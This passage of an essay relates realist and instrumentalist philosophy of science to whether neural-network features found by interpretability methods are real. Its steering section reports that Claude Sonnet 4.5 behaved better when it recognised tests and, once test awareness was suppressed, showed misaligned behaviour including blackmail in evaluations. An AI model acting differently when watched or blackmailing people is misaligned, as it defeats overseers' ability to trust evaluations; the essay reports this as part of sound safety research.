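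Makelov and colleagues ran such a test when they copied the whole MLP. Sutter, Yao and colleagues did something similar by moving prompts around the plane their map had found. For gender and the carry, moving a prompt to where the other kind of prompt naturally lies did not change the output. When they aligned the number of the subject, a feature the model should use, the same move changed the verb. A negative result isn't conclusive, since a layer could contain two real copies of a variable that cancel each other's effects. Makelov and colleagues consider that possible but unlikely to be common.

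Researchers can also check which components write to a direction and which read it. For GPT-2's residual-stream direction, Makelov and colleagues found that the heads known to output the name's position write to it. The direction also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. This is strong evidence because the alignment search used only the model's outputs, not information about those heads.

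Another control is to search for something absurd, like a carry worth 7, or to run the search on a network with random weights. If the search succeeds in either case, its success on the real question is weak evidence. Checking whether edited activations look natural is less reliable, because a parasite feature may change them to values that the model produces on other inputs.

### What a passed test licenses

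If interchange accuracy is high on new inputs, researchers can say that, for pairs of inputs like those tested, copying these coordinates changes the network's output as the algorithm predicts, in the measured share of cases. Wu and colleagues also limit the claim to the interventions performed, even when the accuracy is 100%.

Researchers have to rule out the spurious alternatives before they can say that the network *implements* the algorithm when nobody is editing it. Interchange accuracy alone isn't enough because, as Lin and Liu argued, the search may have found an artefact. Researchers also need the enlarged swap, the removal test, the absurd controls, or evidence about which components write and read the variable.

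The evidence that a network carries out one algorithm may also fit others. Joshi and colleagues call a set of hypotheses that we can't distinguish with the available tests an "equivalence class". For example, one algorithm might store whether one word entails another, while a second stores the two words separately. Both belong to the same class until someone swaps one word without the other.

GPT-2's use of name position meets most of these demands, but the carry in Llama 3.1 8B doesn't. An edit in two dimensions can raise or lower the model's answer by 10, but this doesn't show that the model stores its carry there. The model may still compute a carry and store it elsewhere, or in a form that no linear map can recover.

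## Realist and instrumentalist views of theoretical posits

In 1543 the theologian Andreas Osiander oversaw the printing of Copernicus's *On the Revolutions of the Heavenly Spheres* and added an unsigned preface. Osiander wrote that an astronomer's hypotheses need not be true or even probable, as long as they give the right positions for the planets, but Copernicus thought that the Earth really moves.

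Both readings gave the same numbers, so anyone who only wanted a table of planetary positions could ignore the question. But it mattered to the Catholic Church, which suspended Copernicus's book in 1616. The corrections the Church published in 1620 mostly turned statements that the Earth moves into suppositions. The literal reading also gave astronomers things to look for that the other reading did not. If the Earth really moves, the nearer stars should shift slightly against the farther ones over the year, and something must keep the planets going round. Johannes Kepler, who took the theory literally, looked for a physical cause in the Sun. While doing so, he replaced Copernicus's circles with ellipses, which predicted the planets' positions much better.

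Copernicus was right that the Earth orbits the Sun, but wrong that planetary motions are made up of circles. A realist wants to know which parts of a theory to believe before a later theory shows which were right.

### Why success might be evidence of truth

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* divides realism into three commitments. Realists hold that the world scientists study exists independently of our minds, and that claims about unobservable things, such as protons, are literally true or false. They also hold that our best theories are at least approximately true and so give us knowledge of those things.

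The main argument for realism comes from Hilary Putnam, who wrote in 1975 that it is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Physicists predict some measurements extremely accurately by assuming that electrons exist. If nothing like electrons existed, that accuracy would be an extraordinary coincidence, so something like them probably exists.

Realists give more weight to a theory's predictions of facts that nobody used in building it, because a theory built to fit known data will naturally fit them. In 1818 Siméon Denis Poisson showed that Augustin-Jean Fresnel's wave theory of light implied a bright spot at the centre of a small disc's shadow. Poisson meant this as an objection, but François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. Realists also give weight to detection by independent means. Biologists can see certain dense bodies in blood platelets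 with both light and electron microscopes, which depend on different physics and so are unlikely to produce the same illusion. This evidence is weaker if the makers of one instrument adjusted it to agree with the other.

One objection is that the argument ignores base rates. Suppose that every approximately true theory succeeds, that a fraction *f* of the others do too, and that a fraction *b* of all theories are approximately true. Then

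$$\Pr(\text{true} \mid \text{successful}) = \frac{b}{b + (1-b)f}$$

With *f* at 10%, this probability is 91% if half of all theories are approximately true, but only 9% if one in a hundred is. Nobody knows the actual proportion, *b*. John Worrall replies that the objection misreads the argument by stating it in terms of probabilities.

Bas van Fraassen objects that success needs no such explanation, because scientists discard the theories that fail, much as natural selection removes badly adapted organisms. This selection explains why the theories we still have are successful, but not why a particular one is. Frost-Arnold argues in *The No-Miracles Argument for Realism* that scientists usually reject an explanation that neither predicts anything new nor unifies what they already knew, and that realism, as an explanation of success, does neither.

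These objections weaken the general argument more than the case for a particular posit. Jean Perrin's 1908 case for molecules was based on experiments about molecules, and nobody had to estimate what share of all theories are true to assess it.

### Successful theories that scientists abandoned

Fresnel also held that light is a vibration in an elastic ether that fills space, but no such ether exists. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, lists twelve once-successful theories whose central terms, as far as we can now tell, refer to nothing. They include the phlogiston theory of burning, the caloric theory of heat and two theories of the ether. According to Laudan, ether theories were more successful than atomic theories in the nineteenth century, and James Clerk Maxwell considered the ether better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics.

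A theory can also fail even though its central posits exist. Alfred Wegener was right that continents move, but his theory was strikingly unsuccessful for some thirty years. A theory's success or failure therefore does not establish whether its central posits exist.

Many philosophers have further concluded that our current theories will turn out to be false too. This is the pessimistic induction, and a list of twelve theories is a poor basis for it. The twelve are not a random sample, and some of them, such as the theory that health depends on the balance of four bodily fluids, hardly succeeded by the standards of modern physics. Realists therefore limit their claim to mature sciences. Laudan replies that they tend to define a mature science as one whose new theories preserve the old ones, which makes the claim true by definition. Still, a few good examples are enough to cast doubt on the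 idea that only truth can explain success.

Most realists now respond by dividing theories into parts. Vickers (2013), in *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism*, describes the strategy as finding the components that fuelled a false theory's success and showing that those were approximately true. The speed of sound is a good example. Isaac Newton's formula uses the pressure *P* and density ρ of the air, and Pierre-Simon Laplace, who believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, corrected it:

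$$v_{\text{Newton}} = \sqrt{\frac{P}{\rho}} \approx 280 \text{ m/s}, \qquad v_{\text{Laplace}} = \sqrt{\frac{\gamma P}{\rho}} \approx 331 \text{ m/s}$$

These values are for air at 0°C, where the true speed of sound is about 331 m/s. Laplace reasoned that a sound wave squeezes air too quickly for the heat to escape, so the air warms up and becomes stiffer by a factor γ of about 1.4. The calculation depends on this warming but not on heat being a fluid, so a realist can say that caloric, the supposed heat fluid, contributed nothing to the result.

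If realists sort the working parts of a past theory from the idle ones by checking which parts survived, the sorting gives no guidance about present theories. Kyle Stanford (2003) calls realist victories won this way Pyrrhic. Maxwell's belief in the ether suggests how badly a well-informed scientist without hindsight could judge which parts were idle. A realist who wants to make this distinction in a current theory has to show, from the derivation itself, that the prediction fails without the posit.

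### Rivals that fit the same evidence

Tycho Brahe proposed a system in which the Sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. It gives the same relative positions for the Sun and planets as the Copernican system, so measuring those positions more accurately could never decide between them. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Sceptics generalise this, arguing that every theory has rivals that agree with it about everything observable and disagree about the rest, so the evidence never favours one of them.

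Tycho looked for the yearly shift of the stars and saw none. This could mean that the Earth stands still, or that the stars are too far away for the shift to show. Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a hypothesis yields predictions only together with other assumptions, so a failed prediction alone is not enough to tell which of them is wrong. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel finally measured the shift of a star at about 0.3 seconds of arc, some 200 times too small for Tycho's instruments. Better instruments can resolve this kind of underdetermination, even after centuries.

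To threaten realism permanently, two theories have to stay tied whatever evidence comes in. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics seem to be such a pair. Take a mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k*, displaced by a distance *q*. In the Lagrangian formulation, position and velocity $\dot q$ describe the state:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}m\dot q^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}kq^2, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\frac{\partial L}{\partial \dot q} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial q} \;\Rightarrow\; m\ddot q = -kq$$

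The Hamiltonian formulation uses position and momentum *p* instead:

$$H = \frac{p^2}{2m} + \tfrac{1}{2}kq^2, \qquad \dot q = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p} = \frac{p}{m}, \qquad \dot p = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q} = -kq$$

Since $p = m\dot q$, the last equation also gives $m\ddot q = -kq$. The two formulations predict the same motion but suggest different pictures of it. In the first, the mass follows the path that makes the action, the total of *L* over time, stationary. In the second, the present state determines the next one, moment by moment.

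A realist can reply that the two formulations state the same theory and so don't conflict. For ordinary systems like this one, the rules $p = \partial L/\partial\dot q$ and $H = p\dot q - L$ translate each formulation into the other. The philosopher Jill North objects that the Hamiltonian formulation needs less geometrical structure than the Lagrangian one, so the two attribute different structures to the world. But if the translation does preserve the theory's full content, it is a mistake to ask whether momentum or velocity is the *real* variable.

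Van Fraassen gives an example that is harder to explain away by translation. Newton believed in absolute space, so in his theory the universe as a whole could be at rest or drifting at a constant speed. Those claims contradict each other, but no experiment allowed by the theory could distinguish them. Physicists responded by dropping absolute velocity. A realist can accept this with little difficulty, since no prediction had depended on it.

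Realists also argue that explanatory virtues such as simplicity can decide between theories that fit the evidence equally well. This works only if simplicity is a sign of truth and not just a convenience, and if scientists have thought of the true theory. Stanford argues from the history of science that they often haven't.

### Accepting a theory without believing all of it

Some early instrumentalists held that words for unobservable things have no meaning of their own. On this view, "electron" might simply mean a white streak in a cloud chamber. But physicists also talk about electrons in wires and atoms, where there are no streaks, and philosophers gave up the view.

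Duhem was only partly an instrumentalist. He held that a physical theory classifies experimental laws and doesn't explain them, and in *To Save the Phenomena* (1908) he sided with Osiander on the logic. But he also believed that as theories improve, their classifications come to reflect real relations between things.

Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, set out in *The Scientific Image* (1980), interprets a theory's claims about unobservable things literally but does not require belief in them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, a theory is empirically adequate if everything it says about observable things is true, including things nobody will ever observe. Scientists who accept a theory believe that it is empirically adequate and commit to working with it. "Observable" means observable without instruments. Jupiter's moons are observable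 because a traveller could go and look at them, but cells are not, because a biologist at a microscope sees only an image.

The view appeals to people who want to take fewer risks. A true theory must be empirically adequate, but an adequate theory need not be true, so

$$\Pr(\text{true}) \le \Pr(\text{empirically adequate})$$

Caution alone doesn't justify stopping at empirical adequacy, because it is safer still to believe only that the theory fits everything observed so far. Gideon Rosen points out that our evidence doesn't favour empirical adequacy over this weaker claim. Someone who believes what a theory says about unseen fossils needs a reason not to believe what it says about viruses. Van Fraassen answers that taking one risk doesn't oblige us to take a larger one. That is true, and it justifies stopping somewhere, but it doesn't explain why we should stop at what human eyes can see.

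Constructive empiricism is a view about what science aims at, and van Fraassen allows that an individual may rationally go further and believe that electrons exist. But no laboratory result could make that belief part of accepting a theory. If two microscopes show the same dense bodies, the theory has to account for the matching images, and it can do that whether or not the bodies exist.

### Believing in what experimenters can use

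Ian Hacking became a realist after hearing about a search for quarks, particles that carry a fraction of an electron's charge. The physicists cooled a niobium ball until it became superconducting, suspended it in a magnetic field and gradually changed its charge. If the ball held a loose quark, its charge would pass from negative to positive at plus or minus one-third of an electron's charge instead of at zero. When Hacking asked how they changed the charge, a physicist explained that they sprayed the ball with positrons to raise it or electrons to lower it. Hacking concluded about the positrons and electrons that "if you can spray them then they are real".

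In this experiment, electrons and positrons pass Hacking's test but quarks don't, because the physicists were already using electrons and positrons and were only looking for quarks. Hacking (1997), in *Experimentation and scientific realism*, describes entities that pass as "instruments not for thinking but for doing". The test doesn't require anyone to believe a whole theory of the electron. According to *Reference, Success and Entity Realism*, Hacking doubted that arguments about the truth of theories could ever settle the matter.

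Still, the physicists needed some theory to know that they were spraying positrons. In the eighteenth century, experimenters collected "electrical fluid" in Leyden jars and discharged it to produce sparks and shocks. By Hacking's standard, they had good reason to believe in the fluid. A defender can say that they were manipulating something real, electric charge, but had misdescribed it. I think this is right, but it means that successful manipulation shows that something has these effects without showing how much of the description is correct. Nor does being unable to manipulate something show that it is unreal, since we can't manipulate distant galaxies.

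### Believing in the relations

Henri Poincaré noticed that when physicists gave up Fresnel's ether, they kept Fresnel's equations. When light passes from air into glass, one of these gives the share that the surface reflects, for light polarised in one of the two basic ways:

$$R = \left[\frac{\sin(\theta_1 - \theta_2)}{\sin(\theta_1 + \theta_2)}\right]^2$$

Here $\theta_1$ is the angle at which the light arrives and $\theta_2$ the angle at which it continues through the glass. For ordinary glass and light arriving at 45 degrees, the answer is about 9%. Fresnel derived the equation from vibrations of the ether, and it also follows from Maxwell's theory of electric and magnetic fields.

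In 1989 Worrall based structural realism on the case of Fresnel's theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, he wanted to do justice to both the no-miracles argument and the historical record. On this view, Fresnel's theory succeeded because it had the relations right, although it was wrong about the things related, and the best evidence for a relation is that it survives when scientists replace the theory that described it. Some structural realists go further and hold that an electron is nothing more than its relations.

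Fresnel's equations are unusual in having survived intact. More often an old law survives only as an approximation, as Newton's laws do at speeds far below that of light. Stemeroff (2022) discusses Stathis Psillos's warning that keeping structure might be merely "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice", since physicists naturally reuse equations that work.

Structural realism also faces a logical problem, which the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928. If we know only that *some* relation puts three things in order, we know almost nothing, because any three things can be ordered somehow. To say more, a structural realist has to say which relation it is, and that begins to describe the things themselves.

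### Patterns that compress and predict

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) develops a mild form of realism by comparing beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point rather than a physical part of an object, but engineers find it useful. Dennett contrasts it with the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost, which is also a mathematical point but has no use. He thinks that beliefs are real in the way that centres of gravity are, because we can predict what people will do by attributing beliefs to them.

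To make this precise, Dennett uses a picture of 900 black or white dots that form five vertical bars, with some of the dots flipped at random. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. It may take fewer to send "five bars" and then the exceptions. A pattern is real, Dennett proposes, if some description of the data that uses it is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody has thought of that description. With a fraction *p* of the dots flipped, the most efficient code for the exceptions needs about

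$$900\left[-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\right]$$

bits:

| Dots flipped | Bits for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

At 50% noise, describing the image as bars is no shorter than listing every pixel, so by this standard the bars are no longer there. Below 50%, the pattern is real, but anyone using it must tolerate some errors or add information to correct them.

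A pattern that shortens the record of past data may still fail on new data. In the 1770s astronomers noticed that the distances of the planets from the Sun, with the Earth's distance as 1, follow the rule

$$a = 0.4 + 0.3 \times 2^n$$

with *n* = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth and so on, and 0.4 alone for Mercury. The rule fitted all six known planets to within about 5%, if one skipped *n* = 3. It then fitted Uranus, discovered in 1781 (19.6 predicted, 19.2 observed), and in 1801 an astronomer found the dwarf planet Ceres in the gap at 2.8. But Neptune should have been at 38.8 and is at 30.1. Up to 1846 the rule both compressed and predicted. Nobody has found an accepted cause for it, so it is also a warning to realists about how much two good predictions can prove.

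McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that Dennett's standard can't separate real patterns from spurious ones. Any data set *E* can be split in infinitely many ways into a pattern *A* and a remainder, $E = A + R_A$. Botanists, for instance, find daily, several-day and seasonal patterns in the same measurements of conifers, and attribute each to a different process in the leaves. McAllister concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

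That goes too far, because most ways of splitting the data don't shorten the description. An arbitrary *A* takes as long to write down as the data. But the conifers do show that many patterns can count as real at once, each with its own level of noise. Calling a pattern real in Dennett's sense doesn't imply that it is the only one or that it has a single cause.

### The gene before DNA

In a Nobel lecture in 1934, the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan remarked that geneticists didn't agree on whether genes were real or purely fictitious, and that at the level of their experiments it made no difference. They already had a good deal of evidence from fruit flies, and each view would have picked out a different part of it:

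| View | Evidence about the gene |
|---|---|
| Realism based on success | Calvin Bridges predicted that flies with oddly inherited eye colours would have abnormal sets of chromosomes, and in 1916 reported seeing them under the microscope |
| Constructive empiricism | None required: the theory had only to be right about the flies |
| Entity realism | In 1927 Hermann Muller used flies with known genes as tools for measuring the damage done by X-rays |
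| Structural realism | The order of genes on the map largely survived the discovery, decades later, that they are made of DNA |
| Real patterns | On Alfred Sturtevant's 1913 map, four distances gave approximate rates of recombination for ten pairs of positions |

Morgan's remark was fair about the breeding experiments, which needed only the map, but less fair about the work of Bridges, who predicted something about the cell itself.

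In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond suggests asking what a posit does for a science before asking what it refers to. Scholars explain a pin-and-slot device in the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical calculator, by saying that it represents the Moon's uneven motion. This explanation helps them work out how the gears must move, and they can be wrong about the gears whether or not the bronze "represents" anything in a philosopher's sense. Richmond treats place cells, which are brain cells that fire when an animal is in a particular location, the same way. Richmond calls the position realist because the models have to match the brain's actual causal structure.

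Researchers can run all of these tests on a neural network's learned features more easily than Morgan could run them on the gene, because they can read and change every activation.

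## Whether learned features are real or only useful

The dispute about whether learned features are real is about whether one way of dividing a network into parts is privileged, meaning that it reflects how the network works and not just how someone chose to describe it. The existence of directions in a network's activations is not in doubt, as the existence of genes in chromosomes could be for a geneticist in Morgan's day. Researchers can choose any direction, measure the activity along it exactly and change it at will. A direction picked at random exists in the same sense as one the network relies on, so showing that a direction exists does not show that it is privileged.

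Company accounts raise a similar question. An accountant can divide a year's revenue by product or by region, and both lists are accurate. But if the managers set prices by region, the regional list also reflects how the company makes decisions. In a network, the later layers correspond to the managers. A realist about features holds that some division matches what those layers respond to, and that researchers can find it. An instrumentalist chooses whichever division helps with the task at hand.

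Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a network's output can always be explained completely without features, by recording every calculation that led from the input to the output. This record amounts to a proof that the network gives that output. But people learn little from reading billions of multiplications. They need a shorter explanation, so they posit features, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare to subatomic particles.

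### The no-miracles argument for features

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend realism by using the no-miracles argument twice. They apply it first to the network, arguing that its accurate predictions about data it has never seen would be an extraordinary coincidence if nothing inside it corresponded to regularities in the world. They infer that a successful network contains an explanation of how it reaches its answers, made up of computations on learned representations. They call this the ur-explanation.

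They then apply the argument to the researcher's explanation of the network. Suppose this explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations pass three tests for being representations. The activations must carry information about a property, the network must use that information, and patching it into another input must make the network treat that input as having the property. It would be a coincidence, they argue, if such an explanation did not roughly match the ur-explanation. They conclude that "we ought to be realists about features, as variables of computation", and that each network has only one ur-explanation.

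The argument about the network is reasonable but establishes little. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge, some networks memorise answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb. Even when a network has learned something general, its success doesn't indicate how to divide what it has learned into features. Similarly, a company's profits are evidence that it sets prices sensibly, but not that it sets them by region.

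The argument about the researcher's explanation depends on how often a wrong explanation would succeed. For autoencoder labels, the answer is fairly often. In the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, random vectors determined what excited each latent, and about 30% of those latents still had label scores above 0.7. Suppose that every genuine feature would pass the same test and that one latent in ten is genuine. The chance that a latent which passes is genuine is then

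$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.3} \approx 27\%$$

If half of all latents are genuine, a latent with a good label has a 77% chance of being genuine. This estimate is rough, because some of the random vectors used for comparison may have landed near a genuine feature. But it shows why a good label is weak evidence that a latent is genuine. The evidence is much stronger for the subject-verb agreement latents in Pythia-70M. Swapping their natural values reversed the model's verb preference, while swapping random sets of latents barely changed it.

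Another problem with the claim that there is only one ur-explanation is that different explanations can be equally faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure how faithful an explanation is by comparing the activations it predicts at each layer with the real ones. If two features, *a* and *b*, always occur together, an explanation that posits both predicts the same activations as one that posits a single merged feature. A record of every calculation is also perfectly faithful, and it contains no features. To choose between these explanations, researchers need another standard, such as brevity, or an experiment that removes *a* without *b*.

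Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more cautious when they discuss particular explanations. They think one published account of how a small network does modular arithmetic comes close to the ur-explanation, but they say some other explanations match the model less well layer by layer. They warn that the statistical tests researchers use in practice may be much too weak to support the conclusion.

Latents that recur across seeds are some evidence for realism, since they are unlikely to be accidents of training the autoencoder. But the same error, such as merging *a* and *b*, can occur in every run.

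Realists about features have one advantage over realists about physics, because researchers can remove a feature from a network, or restore it after damaging an earlier layer, and measure the effect on the behaviour it supposedly explains. When a theory succeeds, realists want to believe only the parts responsible for its success, and in the history of science they have often needed hindsight to identify them. For example, nobody could remove the ether from the world to check whether light still behaved as Fresnel predicted.

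### Whether steering meets Hacking's standard

Hacking believed positrons were real because physicists could spray them, and researchers can add a feature to a model's activations. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, interpret steering in this realist way. Their example is Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature, which Anthropic researchers fixed at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. They conclude that the feature is "a causal lever that the system actively exploits", and that the model has something that works like a concept of the bridge.

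The experiment shows that changing the feature can change the model's behavior, but not that the model normally uses the feature this way. The experiment set the feature to ten times its maximum, a value it never reaches on ordinary text, and the edit may work by a route that ordinary text never activates. A latent's effect can also be real but too small to matter at natural values, as seems to be true of Gemma's unknown-entity latent. Joshi and colleagues describe a steering vector as a control handle and want further evidence before anyone calls it a variable in the model's own computation.

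Hacking's standard also required more than making something happen, since the physicists were using positrons to look for something else, quarks. Interpretability has at least one similar case, described in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests, so the result was hard to trust. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for test awareness, derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate rose to about 8%. They were using the vector to study the model's other behaviour.

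Even here, using the vector successfully didn't establish what it was. Google DeepMind notes that such a vector might contain concepts related to misbehaviour and so cause the misbehaviour directly, though its researchers doubt that this happened. They also report that several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but did not lead it to blackmail anyone in the tests. Like the people who drew sparks from "electrical fluid", the experimenters were manipulating something with real effects, but their description of it could still have been wrong.

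Hacking's standard, taken literally, is too easy for a feature to meet. Spraying positrons was evidence that positrons exist, but every direction in a network exists whether or not the network uses it, and a large enough push along most directions will change the output somehow. A better test of whether a direction is privileged is whether later layers respond to the values that earlier layers normally write there. The direction GPT-2 uses for the position of the repeated name passes this test, because researchers have found heads that write to it and heads that read from it.

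### Believing only what good solutions share

Joshi and colleagues suggest a more modest kind of realism. If the evidence fits several descriptions of a network equally well, they advise researchers to believe only what those descriptions have in common. Latent variables are then like coordinates on a map. A distance and an angle can locate the same point as distances east and north, and neither pair of numbers is the real one. They compare this position to structural realism, the view that scientists should believe in the relations a theory describes but not in the things it says are related.

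How much the descriptions share depends on which changes of description the evidence leaves open. Suppose that one researcher's coordinates for a layer are *x* and another's are *Mx*, for some invertible matrix *M*. Since

$$w \cdot x = (M^{-\top} w) \cdot (Mx)$$

any property that the first researcher can detect with a weighted sum, the second can detect too. They can both say that refusal is linearly decodable from the layer, even if they disagree about every individual feature. Joshi and colleagues suggest how much agreement different tasks require:

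| Changes the evidence leaves open | What all the descriptions share | Task that needs this much |
|---|---|---|
| Any linear remixing of the features | Which inputs a weighted sum can separate | Classifying inputs |
| Remixing within a group of features but not between groups | The subspace that each group occupies | Steering |
| Only reordering and rescaling the features | The individual directions | Editing one piece of knowledge |

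The circle of weekdays in Mistral 7B suits a structuralist approach. One autoencoder might represent it with four latents and another with seven, but both would represent the same plane, with the days in the same order around the circle. A structuralist can believe the circle is real without believing that the model has a separate feature for Monday.

In other cases, the descriptions share too little to be informative. Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable latents share a subspace that takes up more than half of the whole space, so it tells us little to say that the model represents something within it. Newman made a similar complaint about structural realism in physics. Good solutions can also share a mistake, as when they all merge *a* and *b*.

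Joshi and colleagues reply that researchers can narrow the possibilities by interacting with the network in new ways. Two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, may look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, an experiment that changes *a* without *b* would distinguish descriptions that fit all earlier evidence. But then the structure researchers should believe in depends on which experiments they can do. Joshi and colleagues accept this and describe their view as "agnostic about deeper ontological commitments", which brings their structuralism close to constructive empiricism.

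Few machine-learning researchers discuss these positions by name. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, tried to infer them from how researchers write, taking words such as "uncover" and "reveal" as evidence that a paper treats structure as discovered, and words such as "construct" and "design" as evidence that it treats structure as imposed by people. Culcu classified three of five papers as structural idealism, the view that people impose structures on experience for their own purposes, and none as structural realism.

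Culcu concludes from five papers that machine learning has overwhelmingly adopted an instrumentalist outlook, but the sample is too small to show that. Even if the papers had been chosen at random and none were realist, up to 45% of all papers could still be realist, at 95% confidence. Culcu chose them partly because they were easy to follow, and was the only person to classify them. They include two surveys of interpretability or explainability and a paper on reasoning with ontologies, but no study of features or circuits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper, which Culcu did not classify, is openly realist.

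### The strong feature hypothesis

One can believe that some features are real without believing that a network consists of nothing else. The weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, which a good deal of evidence now supports, holds that networks represent some properties as directions. The strong form holds that networks represent everything they compute with this way. Many researchers also assumed that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand. The strong form and this assumption together make up the strong feature hypothesis, which implies that a large enough dictionary would completely describe a network. Some people call this outlook SAE realism.

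The strong hypothesis encouraged researchers to train larger and larger dictionaries. But a larger dictionary doesn't necessarily explain more, because one with a latent for every recorded activation would reconstruct them all perfectly without explaining any of them. A complete list of directions might also include some that make no sense on their own. For example, a network that repeats a step several times may keep a count of the repetitions. The network would use this count in its computation, but nothing in the text would correspond to it, so the passages on which it was active would be a poor guide to its meaning.

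Some features might be beyond human understanding, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these "alien concepts". They conjecture that interpretability can succeed only if few important features are alien concepts. A realist can therefore believe that a network has a definite set of features and still doubt that anyone will be able to label them.

Dennett's philosophy of mind suggests a deeper objection, that a system can act on knowledge it doesn't store anywhere. Dennett describes a chess program that a critic said "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description helped predict the program's play, although no part of the program contained that rule. A program could behave this way if it scores positions partly by counting the squares its pieces attack. On an empty board, a queen in the centre attacks 27 squares, while a rook attacks 14, a bishop at most 13 and a knight at most 8, so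 such a program will tend to bring its queen out early, although this preference is only tacit in its code.

A researcher who looked for a "queen out early" feature in this program might well think they had found one. A probe could succeed because the program's internal scores would predict when the queen was about to move. Removing the count of attacked squares would also stop the early queen moves, although it would change the rest of the program's play. To explain what the program does, the researcher would need to describe how it calculates its scores, not just list its supposed beliefs.

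Dennett also argues in *Styles of Mental Representation* that some knowledge has to be tacit. Suppose a chess player moves a knight correctly by consulting an internal statement of the rule. Something must then read that statement and apply it correctly. If it does so by consulting a second statement, the same problem arises. At some point there must be parts that respond correctly without consulting a statement. Search can make knowledge tacit too. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. If it ranks one move above another because of what the search found many moves ahead, some number records the ranking, but there may be no single place that records the reasons.

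These arguments show that the strong hypothesis can't be true of every system, but they don't show how much of a language model's knowledge is tacit, and they don't weaken the evidence for particular features. The circular representation of weekdays is more direct evidence against the version in which every feature is a single direction. Defenders can count circles and other shapes as features too, but if any structure that researchers find counts as a feature, the hypothesis no longer predicts anything.

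### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

SAE realism has lost support since 2024, partly because autoencoders disappointed some of the researchers who had worked hardest on them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of that year improving how well autoencoders reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. They later decided they had learned little from this, because they couldn't tell what a given reconstruction error meant for anything they wanted to do. They learned more by testing a prediction that classifiers built from autoencoder latents would perform better on new kinds of data. The prediction turned out to be mostly false.

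In December 2025 the team announced that it had stopped aiming for a complete account of how networks work. It now judges research by proxy tasks, measurable problems that stand in for a goal researchers can't yet test directly. For example, suppressing a current model's awareness that it is being tested is a proxy for doing the same in a more powerful future model. The team recommends trying the simplest methods first, even if they don't involve looking inside the model.

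When researchers validate a finding, the team asks them not to phrase the evidence purely in terms of interpretability concepts. It considers it weaker evidence to say that a latent is causally meaningful and seems to represent test awareness than to show that steering with a vector made from prompts about tests increases blackmail. This resembles van Fraassen's advice to believe what a theory implies about observable things. But researchers can observe activations as well as behaviour, so the team's preference for evidence about behaviour depends on what matters for its purposes, not on what can be observed.

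The programme is instrumentalist about how to judge research, but its proponents still think that networks contain some "legible structure" that accounts for the main features of their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb. They are willing to ignore or limit the mess and work with the structure. This is close to Dennett's account of real patterns, in which the bars in a noisy picture are real even though a description that mentions only the bars gets some of the dots wrong.

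Google DeepMind still recommends autoencoders for finding things that nobody was looking for. Peng and colleagues agree, and propose uses in the social and health sciences as well as in auditing AI models. How much realism this requires depends on what the discovery is about. If a latent leads a researcher to suspect that headlines with a certain theme attract more readers, the researcher can test the idea on headlines and readers, and it makes no difference whether the language model uses the latent. But a researcher who suspects that a model has a hidden goal has to test that idea on the model itself.

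The entity latents in Gemma illustrate the difference between real and useful features. The search that found them did not depend on whether the model answers, but steering with them later changed whether it did. Google DeepMind, whose researchers supervised the project, finds the steering result interesting for this reason. It is a small no-miracles argument that the latents are real. The team now thinks, however, that the work mattered more as evidence that autoencoders are good for exploration than for what it revealed about made-up answers. That judgement holds even though the latents turned out to have little effect at the values they naturally take.

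Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends the goal that Google DeepMind gave up. Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argues that looking inside a model can distinguish between hypotheses that are hard to tell apart by observing its behaviour, much as a debugger can reveal a mistake that might otherwise take a programmer many experiments to find. Gao also argues that people who know why a method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

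As evidence of progress, Gao cites circuits that use about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. By comparison, the indirect-object circuit, which explains a behaviour of roughly similar complexity, has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total. The smaller circuits come from new models that Gao and colleagues trained to have sparse connections, so the researchers partly built in their simplicity. Gao thinks the methods could probably be extended to existing models. Until someone does that, the results show only that a network can work through a few simple parts, which leaves open whether ordinary networks do.

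Gao concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding that researchers have devised, and treats this as room for improvement. In a reply to the essay, one critic argued that full understanding is unattainable because AI models reflect a very detailed world. To answer a question about a model with certainty, the critic argued, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in it that could make the answer wrong. The critic also asked what makes the programme ambitious rather than pragmatic if Gao settles for answers that are only more reliable.

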